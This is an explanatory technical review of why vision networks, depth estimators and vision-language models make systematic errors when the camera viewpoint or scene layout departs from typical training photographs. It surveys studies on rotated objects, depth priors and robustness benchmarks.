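# Systematic failures of vision models when viewpoint or scene geometry departs from their training images

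## How cameras form images and how training photographs are alike

A vision network is a neural network that takes in images and produces outputs such as the names of the objects in a scene, the distance to what each pixel shows, or the next movement of a robot arm. Such networks learn mostly from photographs taken with the camera upright and at about eye height. Their errors grow when the camera rolls, rises or moves, or when the scene has an unusual layout. *Spatial Arena* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that estimate distance from a single picture, using a handheld rig with one upright camera and two rolled ones. In the same scenes, three leading networks made errors a little over twice as large on pictures from the rolled cameras as on pictures from the upright one.

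The causes lie partly in how a camera turns a scene into a picture and partly in which pictures people take.

### From scene to image

The simplest camera is a dark box with a tiny hole in one wall. Each spot on the opposite wall receives light from one direction only, so an upside-down image forms there. Lenses gather more light, but the geometry stays nearly the same. To avoid the inversion, textbooks imagine an image plane in front of the hole, at the same distance from it. Put the hole at the origin and let Z be the distance straight ahead along the viewing axis, X the distance to the right and Y the distance downwards. A scene point (X, Y, Z) then appears in the image at

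x = f · X / Z,  y = f · Y / Z

where f, the focal length, is the distance from the hole to the image plane. *Pinhole Image Formation and linear perspective*, an online textbook chapter from MIT, derives this from two similar triangles. One has height Y and base Z, the other height y and base f, so y/f must equal Y/Z. The division by Z is what makes distant things small: at twice the depth, an object is half as tall in the image.

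Focal length also sets how much of the scene fits in the frame. For a sensor of width w and a lens of focal length f, the horizontal field of view is 2 · arctan(w / 2f), so on a 36 mm sensor a 24 mm lens covers about 74 degrees and a 50 mm lens about 40. Software usually expresses f in pixels. Cropping a photograph to its central half and enlarging it to the original size has the same geometric effect as doubling f, which is one reason the focal length of a picture from the internet is often unknown.

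The viewpoint is the position and orientation of the camera relative to the object or scene. Three numbers describe the position and three the orientation. The most important here are the camera's height above the ground, its pitch (rotation up or down) and its roll (rotation about the viewing axis). In a picture from a level camera, the horizon runs straight across the middle. Pitching the camera down moves the horizon up by f · tan(pitch), which is 176 pixels for a focal length f of 1000 pixels and a pitch of 10 degrees. Roll turns the horizon by the same angle as the camera. Raising the camera leaves the horizon in place but moves points on the ground further below it. With a level camera 1.5 m above a flat floor, a point on the floor 10 m away appears 150 pixels below the horizon, and at a camera height of 3 m it appears 300 pixels below.

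### Why one image fits many scenes

Depth is the distance Z from the camera to a surface, measured along the direction the camera faces. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, a survey by Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), instead defines it as the distance along each pixel's ray. The two definitions agree at the centre of the image, but at the side edge of a 90-degree view the distance along the ray is 1.41 times Z.

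Two angles describe how a surface is oriented. Slant is the angle between the surface and a plane that faces the camera squarely, so a wall photographed head-on has a slant of 0 degrees. *Spatially invariant computations in stereoscopic vision* defines slant as the angle between the line of sight and the surface normal (the direction perpendicular to the surface), which is the same angle at the centre of the image. Tilt is the direction in the image in which a slanted surface recedes. *The lawful imprecision of human surface tilt estimation in natural scenes* (Kim and Burge, 2018) gives the ground as an example of a 90-degree tilt, since it recedes towards the top of the picture, and the sides of a tree trunk as examples of 0 and 180 degrees. Tilt in this sense applies only to surfaces, and the terms for camera rotation are pitch and roll.

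A single image does not determine any of these quantities. With f = 1000 pixels again, a man 1.8 m tall standing 6 m away is 300 pixels tall in the image. A 0.9 m cardboard figure of him at 3 m and an 18 m statue at 60 m are also 300 pixels tall. If every size and distance in a scene grows by the same factor k, the factor cancels in f · kX / kZ and the image stays the same.

Shape is ambiguous too. Suppose the left edge of a billboard measures 200 pixels and the right edge 160. The billboard may be a strongly slanted rectangle, 2 m high, with its left edge 10 m away and its right edge 12.5 m away, or it may face the camera squarely at 10 m and taper from 2 m to 1.6 m. An unknown focal length adds a further ambiguity, because the man is again 300 pixels tall when seen from 12 m through a lens with f = 2000 pixels. Liu and colleagues rendered one room with two pinhole cameras that had different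 fields of view and were placed at different distances, and obtained similar pictures with different depths.

*Single-view Geometry*, a course chapter from the University of Illinois, uses a photograph of a man in a field to show that different scenes can produce the same image. A painting on the ground could produce this one, and so could a set of floating objects. Very few of the infinitely many possible scenes are plausible, though, and a network trained on enough scenes can pick out a likely one. A system's prior is what it expects before it uses the image, and a vision network's prior comes from how often things appear in its training images. People also have priors. The makers of *The Lord of the Rings* placed actors at different distances from the camera so that they seemed to stand side by side, and viewers saw a tall wizard among small hobbits.

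### Five kinds of model

An image classifier takes one image and outputs a score for each category on a list. Its training set pairs photographs with labels. Training adjusts the network until the right label tends to get the highest score, but doesn't require it to output where the camera was.

A depth network predicts a depth for every pixel of a single image. Some networks predict metric depth, in metres. Others predict relative depth, which is correct only up to an unknown scale and sometimes an unknown shift, and some predict disparity, which is proportional to the inverse of depth. The depth values for training come from depth cameras, laser scanners, reconstructions from many photographs, or simulators. Networks can also be trained without measured depth. One method uses the network's depth estimate to warp one video frame into the next, and trains the network to reduce the mismatch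 between the warped frame and the real one. Another uses labels produced by existing models. Liu and colleagues report that Depth Anything, a widely used depth network, learned from 1.5 million labelled images and 62 million that other models had annotated. Many current depth networks also start from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, so the regularities of ordinary photographs can influence them even when all the depth labels come from a simulator.

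Multi-view reconstruction networks take two or more images and estimate the scene's geometry and the cameras' parameters. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025) traces the approach to DUSt3R, which takes a pair of images and predicts a 3D position for every pixel in the coordinates of one of the two cameras. The network in *VGGT* (2025) takes from one to hundreds of images and computes camera parameters, depth maps and 3D points in less than a second. It is trained by comparing these outputs directly with datasets of known geometry. To train its successor, *VGGT-Ω*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled about 4 million annotated scenes and videos. They also used 18 million videos without annotation, training one copy of the network to match the output of another copy that received altered versions of the same frames. For each image,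 this network outputs a depth map and nine numbers for the camera: four for its rotation, three for its position and two for its field of view. When views overlap, a network can find the same point in several images and work out its depth from the differences. With a single view, as Chen and colleagues point out, it can rely only on learned expectations about the layout of scenes.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers usually join an image network to a language model, train the pair on images with accompanying text, and then train it on questions paired with good answers. A VLM can name objects, identify the nearer of two, or estimate a distance in metres, but it has no built-in model of a camera.

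A robot policy takes camera images, often with the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction, and outputs the next motor command. Policies built on a VLM are called vision-language-action models. Most policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and the network learns to reproduce the person's commands from the recorded images. The camera usually stays fixed, so thousands of recorded attempts may share a single viewpoint.

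### Distribution shift

All five kinds of model work best on images like those they trained on. A distribution shift is a difference between the training images and the images people later use the model on. In the textbook setting of *Environment and Distribution Shift*, the training data are sampled from one probability distribution over inputs x and correct answers y, and the test inputs come from another distribution.

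Noise, added blur and changes of style, such as from photograph to drawing, are distribution shifts that alter the finished picture. They leave each object's position in the frame and its correct depth unchanged. A change of viewpoint alters the coordinates X, Y and Z that go into the projection formula, so it moves and reshapes objects in the image, hides some surfaces and uncovers others. An unusual scene, such as a chair hanging upside down from a ceiling, changes the same coordinates without moving the camera.

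The correct answer may change as well. Roll is the mildest case for a depth network because every point keeps its Z, so the correct depth map is the old one rotated with the image. Raising the camera is harder to handle because it changes the depth at a given image position. A floor point 150 pixels below the horizon is 10 m away when the camera is 1.5 m above the floor, but 20 m away when the camera is at 3 m. A network that has learned to link that position with 10 m will now predict half the true depth, even if the image is sharp and clean.

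### What training photographs have in common

Photographers keep the horizon level by convention and because people prefer how it looks (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Breaking the Horizontal Prior*). The ground therefore fills the bottom of most pictures, and sky or ceiling fills the top. Camera heights fall in a narrow range because most pictures are taken by a standing person or from a mount on a car. Few are taken from ankle height or a rooftop. Objects appear in their usual poses, such as chairs standing on their legs, and few pictures show the underside of a bus.

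Measured depth also has a limited range. Indoor depth cameras reach only a few metres, and the laser scanners on cars have a maximum range, so few training images have reliable depth for both near and far surfaces.

These regularities are easy for a network to rely on. If the lower part of the picture is nearly always close ground, a network that relies on this will be right on nearly every training image, so training produces almost no errors that would correct it. Most of the regularities also depend on gravity, so they fail together. When a camera rolls by 90 degrees, the horizon becomes vertical, the ground moves to one side of the frame, and every chair appears to lie on its side.

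### Measuring an error in depth

The usual score for a depth network is the absolute relative error (AbsRel), the mean over pixels of the depth error divided by the true depth. With M pixels, predicted depths a and true depths y, it is

AbsRel = (1/M) · Σ |a − y| / y

Lower is better, and 0.10 means that predicted depths are wrong by 10% on average. A pixel's error can be at most 1 if its depth is underestimated, but has no upper limit if its depth is overestimated.

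A network that predicts relative depth would score badly for lacking a scale it never tried to predict. Evaluators therefore align its output first, which means that they fit a scale, and often a shift, that brings the prediction as close as possible to the true depth. Here is an example with three pixels:

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | AbsRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True depth (m) | 2 | 4 | 10 | |
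| Raw prediction | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.533 |
| Scaled by 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.067 |
| Scaled by 2.71, shifted by −1 | 1.71 | 4.43 | 9.86 | 0.088 |

The scale of 2 is the median true depth divided by the median prediction. It makes A and B exact and leaves C 20% too near. The last row uses the scale and shift that minimise the sum of squared errors in metres. This fit gives the most weight to the far pixel, where errors in metres are largest, and it has a higher AbsRel even though it adjusts two numbers instead of one. For a network that predicts disparity, the scale and shift should be fitted in inverse depth, before the conversion to metres.

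Alignment completely removes some errors. A network that places everything at half its true distance has zero error after alignment. But no single scale and shift can correct a prediction that is accurate up to 5 m and squeezes everything beyond that towards the camera. After aligning every image with a scale and a shift, Chen and colleagues found an average AbsRel across their single-image test sets of 10.8% for VGGT-Ω and 23% for Gemini 4 Argon, the best VLM they queried.

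## Recognising objects from unusual viewpoints

The correct label for an object in an image doesn't depend on the viewpoint. A fire engine lying on its side is still a fire engine, even though its picture looks very different from the usual one. A classifier has to learn from its training photographs which differences between pictures don't affect the label, and those photographs rarely show a fire engine on its side.

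### A search through poses

In 2018 the standard test for image classifiers was ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how well classifiers with good ImageNet scores recognised the same kinds of object in arbitrary positions. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic, all from ImageNet categories that matter in traffic. Twenty were vehicles, and the rest were objects such as traffic lights and park benches. They rendered each object against a plain grey background and gave the images to Inception-v3, a Google classifier that labels 77% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

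They first checked that the renderings weren't causing the errors. Inception-v3 was right 83% of the time when the objects were upright, turned in 30-degree steps about the vertical axis and placed at three distances.

Alcorn and colleagues then generated a million random poses per object in each of three lighting conditions, varying all three rotation values and all three position values. The classifier correctly labelled 3.09% of the pictures for the median object, 0.29% for a jeep, 3.5% for a school bus, 26% for a street sign and 50% for an umbrella. It mislabelled three footballs, which look much the same from every side, in only 4% to 5% of poses. Across all objects, the wrong labels covered 990 of the 1,000 categories.

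Rotation alone does not account for the 97% failure rate. The random poses also varied in distance over a range of 28 units, whereas the check with upright objects had used distances of 4, 6 and 8. The correct answers came mostly from objects near the camera. Only the centre of the object had to lie within the frame, so parts of a close object could fall outside it. Some poses also hide the features that distinguish one category from another, and Alcorn and colleagues call labelling arbitrary poses an ill-posed task.

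To separate the causes better, they next took 100 poses of each object that the network had labelled correctly and redrew one of the six numbers at random, holding the other five fixed. Changing the angle about the vertical axis produced an error in 69% of cases, and changing the angle about either of the other two axes produced one in 81% to 83%. Changing the distance produced an error in 81% of cases, but shifting the object sideways did in only 42%. The smallest rotation that led to an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees.

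Alcorn and colleagues also searched for poses that would make the network output a particular wrong label. They estimated how a small change in each number describing the object's pose would alter the network's score for that label, then adjusted the pose to raise the score. This method produced the chosen label in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search. Researchers have since used automated searches for the worst viewpoints to measure robustness.

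Other networks share many of these failures, including one trained on different photographs. Two other classifiers trained on ImageNet also failed on nearly all the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence, AlexNet on 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 on 99.4%. The AlexNet figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because AlexNet failed on 99.67% of random poses. YOLOv3, which locates and names objects and was trained on a different collection of photographs, is a better comparison. It failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, but on only 19% of those that Inception-v3 got right with high confidence.

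The training photographs also lacked such poses. For a sample of the failures, Alcorn and colleagues checked the five most similar of the roughly 1,300 training photographs in the same category, and none resembled the failed pose. Inception-v3 failed on real objects as well as renderings, mislabelling a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella that the team filmed from odd angles.

### Training on the failures

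An obvious remedy is to add the failed poses to the training set. Alcorn and colleagues did this with AlexNet, adding 1,300 pictures of each of the 30 objects. The error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. For seven new objects from the same categories, such as a second model of a vehicle already in the set, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

They offer two untested explanations. The grey background could have distinguished the added pictures from ordinary photographs, and with only 30 objects to tell apart, the network could have relied on features unrelated to shape. Their labelling may have made such shortcuts easier. They put the added pictures into 30 new categories instead of the existing ones, so the training never required the network to give an overturned school bus the same label as an upright one. A wider range of 3D models might have worked better,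 but no large public collection of sufficient quality existed at the time.

In 2019, Barbu and colleagues studied the question using real photographs. Their test set, *ObjectNet*, controlled the viewpoint, the rotation of the object and the background instead of leaving them to photographers' habits. Rendering still gives more control, because an experimenter can turn an object without changing anything else.

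### Thirty-eight networks compared

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) compared 38 networks on rendered images of 17 objects from ImageNet categories, including an airliner, a forklift, a park bench and a hammerhead shark. They turned each object through a full circle in two-degree steps, about one axis at a time, and rendered it separately against two fitting photographs and a plain grey background, which gave 27,540 pictures. They used only objects for which ResNet-50 correctly labelled more than 90% of the pictures within 10 degrees of upright. Each object stayed at a fixed distance from the camera so that changes in size could not add to the errors.

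Every network lost accuracy when the objects left their upright pose, by between 14.5 and 45.5 percentage points and by 29.5 on average. The networks had between 22 million and 645 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It made little difference whether a network was convolutional, which slides small filters across the picture, or a transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and compares them. It also made little difference whether the network had learned from labels, captions or pictures alone.

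The amount of training data mattered more. Networks trained only on ImageNet's roughly one million photographs ranked lowest. A version of Noisy Student, a classifier trained on 300 million images, had the smallest drop, at 14.5 points. However, a large training set was not enough without a large network. A smaller Noisy Student network, with 66 million parameters instead of 480 million, did no better than many networks trained on far fewer images.

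SWAG had the largest training set, 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, and the best ImageNet score of the collection, but it was less accurate than Noisy Student on unusual poses. Abbas and Deny point out that Noisy Student's training included rotated and sheared copies of its pictures, whereas SWAG's included only cropped and mirrored ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore doesn't fully predict accuracy on unusual poses, and researchers call the unexplained part effective robustness.

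Adding rotated copies of training images helps only with some rotations. Abbas and Deny compared three conditions: rotating the whole picture, which has the same effect as camera roll; rotating the object within the image plane while the background stayed upright; and rotating the object out of the image plane, so that other sides came into view. Noisy Student, whose training included rotated pictures, performed very well when the whole picture was rotated but still lost accuracy in the other two conditions. Rotating a flat photograph of a bus never brings its underside into view, so it cannot supply training examples of that view. For most networks, out-of-plane rotations were slightly harder than rotations of the object within the image plane, and accuracy was lowest at about 90 degrees.

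Weaker networks recognised rotated objects better when the background stayed upright, but the best networks did better when it turned with the object. Abbas and Deny infer that the weaker networks use familiar features of the background, while a mismatch between object and background disrupts the best ones. Consistent with this, rotating only the background lowered the weaker networks' accuracy, and removing the natural backgrounds raised accuracy only for the best networks.

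Combining several changes lowers accuracy more than any one of them alone. Rotating objects about all three axes lowered accuracy by 6 to 16.5 points more than rotating them about a single axis. When the objects were also smaller, the total drop was 24.5 to 78.2 points. For most networks, accuracy on objects that were both rotated and shrunken could be predicted by multiplying the accuracies for each change alone. For example, a network that recognises 80% of rotated objects and 70% of small ones should recognise about 56% of objects that are both. This may partly explain why Alcorn and colleagues, who varied six parameters at once, found so few correct answers.

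Some of Noisy Student's errors occur because the view hides the features that distinguish the object. A hammerhead shark is hard for anyone to name when its head is out of sight, and a jeep seen from below could be almost any car. But the network also labelled a tank at 90 degrees as a shield, a cannon as a harp or a guillotine, and a bicycle in many poses as a unicycle.

### Why the gap was smaller in real photographs

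Abbas and Deny repeated the test with about 1,000 pictures from each of ten categories in Common Objects in 3D, a dataset made by workers who filmed everyday objects while walking around them. For comparison, they used the same categories in ImageNetV2, whose photographs mostly show objects in their usual views. On average, the networks scored 5.2 points lower on the filmed objects, but four of those trained on very large datasets did almost equally well on both.

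Their tentative explanation is that people who walk around an object don't see it from every unusual angle. The way they built their rendered set supports this. Turning a truck about its vertical axis, which changes the view as walking around it does, gave pictures that looked normal, so they left that rotation out and only tipped the truck over. The two tests therefore covered largely different viewpoints, and the rendered one concentrated on those that internet photographs lack.

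The figure of 5.2 points is also less exact than the drops on rendered objects. It compares different photographs of different objects, so framing, lighting and clutter can widen or narrow the gap. It is good evidence that walking around an upright object reduces a model's accuracy only modestly, but it doesn't show that models are reliable on real photographs in general, because the workers had no reason to film a bench standing on its end. A delivery robot that circles a parked car faces something like the 5.2-point drop, and one that comes across an overturned car faces something closer to the larger drops on rendered objects.

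### People, with and without time to look

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave people and networks the same test. They rendered 51 objects without a background and showed the large Noisy Student network 180 random rotations of each. For each object they kept one upright view, one rotated view that the network had labelled correctly and, where they could find one, a rotated view that it had mislabelled. This left 147 pictures. The task was to choose between two names for the object, the right one and a wrong one taken from the network's guesses, so random guessing would score 50%.

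Half of the 24 participants first saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, and the other half for 150. A flickering pattern of coloured squares then interrupted further processing of the picture. Afterwards, participants saw the pictures again with no time limit and took two seconds on average. Ollikka and colleagues also tested five classifiers and seven models that combine images and text. They left out the classifier Noisy Student because they had used it to help select the pictures.

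| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

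When people had enough time, rotation made no measurable difference to how well they recognised objects. With only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly on rotated objects as the classifiers did.

The choice of pictures explains only part of the gap between people and the classifiers. It favoured people, since 45 of the 96 rotated views were chosen because a neural network had failed on them. But on the 51 that Noisy Student had labelled correctly, the five classifiers still averaged only 80%, while people were right nearly every time.

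A classifier of this kind passes the picture through a fixed series of layers once, so a longer look would change nothing, whereas the brain can keep processing what it saw. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people need the extra time because the brain may gather evidence gradually, or because later visual areas may send signals back to earlier ones, a process that seems to begin after about 80 milliseconds. The improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds fits both ideas and comes too early for eye movements to explain. An older experiment by the psychologist Pierre Jolicoeur (1985) provides similar evidence, since people took longer to name drawings of everyday objects the further the drawings were from upright.

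Similar scores needn't mean similar errors. Two observers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of the pictures by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), counting the cases in which both are right and those in which both are wrong. Error consistency, the measure used here, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the largest amount possible:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

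By this measure, the classifiers' errors were more like one another's than like those of people who saw the images for 40 milliseconds. All the classifiers labelled a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, presumably because of its thin legs, while most people got it right. Given a choice between jellyfish and lampshade, most people mislabelled a jellyfish, but the classifiers did not. Ollikka and colleagues infer that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on detail. They base this on looking through examples, and an experiment that changes texture and shape separately would be a proper test.

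The two Gemini models are the exception among the machines. One possible reason is that models of this type receive the two names together with the picture and can check each name against it, as a person can. But GPT-4o and the Claude models could do this too, so it can't be the whole explanation. Ollikka and colleagues also suggest that the models' training data may differ, but outsiders can't inspect it. Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, but the scoring counted any answer outside the two options as wrong, so its result may not reflect recognition alone.

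### Categories, viewpoints and their combinations

Suppose a network has seen one car model only from the front and another only from the side. It should also recognise the first car from the side if it has learned to identify that car independently of viewpoint, but should fail if it has learned only the combinations of car and viewpoint in its training set.

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) could name both an object's category and its viewpoint when that pairing was missing from training. Their main rendered set combined five car models with five ranges of viewing direction, each 18 degrees wide, giving 25 combinations. They held out five combinations, using each car and each direction once, and trained on some of the other 20. Every car and every direction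 still appeared in training, so only the pairings were new at test.

Madan and colleagues then added more combinations to the training set while keeping the total number of pictures constant, so each combination had fewer pictures. Accuracy on the held-out combinations rose substantially. Accuracy on new pictures of the trained combinations fell somewhat, because the task had become more varied. The same pattern appeared with photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, and with handwritten digits in different positions and sizes. They also checked that the gain didn't arise merely because the added training views were closer in angle to the held-out ones.

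So a network can do either, and the variety of its training pairs decides how far it separates the category from the viewpoint. To see how the separation comes about, Madan and colleagues measured individual neurons, the units whose activity the network passes from layer to layer. Take a neuron that responds most to one car. Let â be its average activity for that car, and ā its average activity for the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its selectivity is

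S = (â − ā) / (â + ā)

Its invariance I is 1 minus the difference between its highest and lowest activity for that car across the viewpoints. The specialisation score is √(S · I).

For example, a neuron whose activity averages 0.8 for its preferred car and 0.2 for the others has a selectivity of 0.6. If its activity for the preferred car stays between 0.7 and 0.9 from every direction, its invariance is 0.8 and its score is 0.69. Another neuron might respond fully to that car from four directions but not at all from the fifth, so it would be useless for recognising the car from the fifth direction. It has the same average and selectivity as the first neuron, but its invariance and score are both 0.

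As training covered more combinations of category and viewpoint, the neurons' typical specialisation score rose along with accuracy on the held-out combinations. This held both for neurons that respond to a category from any viewpoint and for neurons that respond to a viewpoint whatever the category. Two separate networks, one for category and one for viewpoint, also did much better on new combinations than a single network that shared its layers between the tasks. Doubling the width of the shared network brought no comparable benefit, so the advantage didn't come from having more neurons. The link between specialised neurons and better recognition is a correlation, since Madan and colleagues did not alter the neurons to test whether accuracy would change.

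ImageNet is a harder case than the grid. In the grid experiments, the network had seen other cars from each held-out direction, but hardly any vehicle in ImageNet appears upside down, so a network trained on it has almost no examples of that view. Alcorn and colleagues added the missing views, but they used only one object per category and gave the new images separate labels. The grid experiments suggest that the network needed many different objects in many poses, all labelled with their ordinary names.

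### Features as a camera moves around an object

Many current systems start from a general-purpose image network instead of training a classifier from scratch. The network turns each patch of a picture into a list of numbers, called a feature. If the feature for the arm of a sofa changes greatly as the camera moves, every system built on that network inherits the problem.

*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven such networks without further training. The test images covered 15 categories, such as sofas, toilets and toy cows, from MVImgNet, a large collection of frames that show objects from many known camera positions. Each object appeared in seven frames, spaced 15 degrees apart from 0 to 90 degrees, measured from the first frame of the recording.

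The task was segmentation, which means assigning every part of the picture to an object category or the background. Lilova and colleagues stored features of patches from some of the views together with their correct labels. For each patch in a new view, they found the 30 most similar stored features and combined their labels. The score for each category is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. These scores are averaged over the categories, and a perfect score is 1.

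In the easiest condition, they stored views at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees and tested the angles in between. In a harder condition, they stored only the views at 0 and 90 degrees, so the network still had a stored view on either side of each test angle. In the most extreme condition, they stored only the view at 0 degrees, and every test view lay beyond it.

| | Four stored views | 0° and 90° only | 0° only | Largest fall in one step |
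|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.790 | 0.773 | 0.021 |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.027 |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.734 | 0.701 | 0.027 |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.748 | 0.686 | 0.056 |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.592 | 0.506 | 0.097 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.530 | 0.481 | 0.055 |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.462 | 0.115 |

The last column uses scores from the extreme condition, each divided by the same network's score at 0 degrees. Lilova and colleagues define a breaking point as a fall of at least 0.10 between neighbouring angles. Only TIPS has one, at 30 degrees. C-RADIOv2 misses the threshold by only 0.003, which is too small a margin to treat the two networks differently. The other five decline without a sudden collapse, and most of their loss occurs in the first steps away from the stored view.

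Removing the reference at 90 degrees reduced DINOv3's performance very little and TIPS's a great deal. Lilova and colleagues attribute the stability of the three DINO networks to their training, which rewards similar features for altered copies of the same picture, and they suspect that training on captions weakens the features of individual parts. CLIP fits this explanation poorly, because it learned from images and captions but its performance declined almost as gradually as DINOv2's.

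The good result for DINOv2 also matters for the depth networks built on it. But the cameras in this test moved no more than 90 degrees around objects in normal positions, as the objects were in Common Objects in 3D, so the test does not show how DINOv2's features would change for an overturned sofa. For classifiers, Lilova and colleagues also point to Ruan and colleagues (2023), who trained networks against difficult viewpoints. This made the networks less sensitive to changes in 3D viewpoint than training with ordinary rotated copies of the pictures would.

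### Vision-language models in 2026

By 2024 at least one family of VLMs could choose the right name for an isolated, rotated object almost as reliably as a person. In two benchmarks from 2026, VLMs still had difficulty answering questions about whole scenes, although neither benchmark included the leading models at the end of that year.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight VLMs on the same multiple-choice questions with pictures altered in 49 ways. Its main results are averages over nine of these models. On MMBench, a test in which most answers depend on the picture, flipping the image vertically lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, while severely darkening it lowered accuracy by only 1.6. The flip lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 alterations that varied in strength did at their strongest. Removing the pictures altogether lowered accuracy by 46.7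 points, so the flip eliminated about 22% of the accuracy gained from having them.

Not all of that loss comes from the unusual orientation. A vertical flip rotates the image by 180 degrees and also mirrors it, and mirroring reverses any writing. A horizontal flip, which leaves everything upright, lowered scores by 6.9 points. A horizontal flip also swaps left and right, and a vertical flip swaps above and below, but the questions and their correct answers stayed the same, so some answers marked wrong may have been right for the flipped image. Rotation by graded amounts did less damage and was not among the five most damaging alterations on MMBench for any of the nine models.

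Flipping the images vertically lowered the score by 4.2 points on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions that models can often answer without the image. A model that barely uses the images can seem robust to flipping them, so the difference between the two tests is a reason to be cautious about overall scores.

*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested 16 VLMs on scenes a robot might meet. One of its 16 types of difficulty is extreme viewpoint, which covers views from above, low down and the side. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, an open model, scored highest on this type at 64.6%. GPT-5.5 scored 50.0%, Gemini 3.1 scored 42.9%, and a small Molmo2 model scored lowest at 36.3%. Scores rose with model size in the Qwen3-VL family, from 38.1% to 52.4% and 57.1%, but the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 scored lower than the two smaller models in its family.

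These figures don't show how much the unusual viewpoints reduced accuracy, because Wu and colleagues give no score for the same questions about ordinary views. Several models found the extreme viewpoints no harder than the rest of the benchmark. GPT-5.5, for example, scored higher on them than its overall average of 46.2%. The tasks also went well beyond naming objects. Some required the model to mark a target or a free place to put something down, and part of the score for marking required an almost perfect match with the correct box. Answers were limited to 64 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have disadvantaged models that reason at length before answering.

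A smaller comparison by Wu and colleagues did use the same scenes and questions before and after editing the pictures to make them harder. Scores for the three Qwen families fell by 15.5 to 24.1 points. InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 lost less than one point, but they had answered only 10% to 12% of the questions correctly before the edits, so their scores had little room to fall. The edits changed lighting, materials and clutter as well as viewpoint, so these losses don't isolate the effect of viewpoint either.

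Wu and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no retraining. One model identifies what makes the picture difficult, an image editor tries to correct it, and the first model answers using both versions. This raised the overall accuracy of the smallest Qwen3-VL model from 43.2% to 49.0%. Brightening a dark picture or enlarging a small object brings out detail that the camera recorded, but an extreme viewpoint may hide the useful side of the object, which an editor would have to invent.

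## How regularities in training scenes become predictable depth errors

Depth errors are easier to predict than classification errors, since a classifier shown an overturned bus may output almost any label. A depth network has to estimate a depth for every pixel. Where the image leaves several depths possible, the estimate that scores best in training is close to the depths that were common in the training images. Estimates of unusual distances therefore tend to be shifted toward the common ones.

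### The best guess when several depths are possible

Suppose ten patches in the training images look identical to a network. Four show a surface 2 m away, four show one 5 m away, and two show one 25 m away. The network has to give all ten the same depth, and the best depth to predict depends on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

| Loss | Best single output |
|---|---|
| Squared error in metres | 7.8 m |
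| Absolute error in metres | 5 m |
| Squared error in log depth | 4.8 m |
| Absolute error divided by true depth | 2 m |

With squared error, the average loss for an output a is the average of (a − y)² over the true depths y. Its slope, 2(a − mean of y), is zero when a equals the mean, so the mean is the best output. With absolute error, raising the output by 1 cm adds 1 cm of error for every patch nearer than the output and removes 1 cm for every patch farther away, so the best output is the median, with half the patches on each side. Dividing the error by the true depth makes a one-metre error count 12.5 times as much on a 2 m surface as on a 25 m surface, which lowers the best output to 2 m. Under all four losses, the best output is far too near for the 25 m surfaces, and under three of them it is too far for the 2 m surfaces.

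The same reasoning holds for any image x. The output with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the posterior, the distribution of depths y that remain possible given the image, and the output with the lowest expected absolute error is its median. Bayes' rule splits the posterior into two factors:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y)

The factor p(x | y) is the probability of this image if the depth is y. The factor p(y) is the frequency of that depth in the training images, which acts as the network's prior. A depth network that reached the lowest possible average loss on its training distribution would give the same outputs as a system that applied this rule exactly, even though nobody programs the rule into it. A well-trained network comes close to that on images like its training images. The prior has more influence when the image is more ambiguous, and none when only one depth could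 have produced the image.

### How strongly the prior pulls

The pull has a simple formula when both distributions are Gaussian. Let the prior have mean μ and variance τ², and let the image supply a cue m, which equals the true value plus random noise of variance σ². The posterior mean is then

estimate = w · m + (1 − w) · μ,  with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The weight w on the evidence is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the cue variance. A Gaussian's mean and median are the same, so minimizing squared error gives the same estimate as minimizing absolute error.

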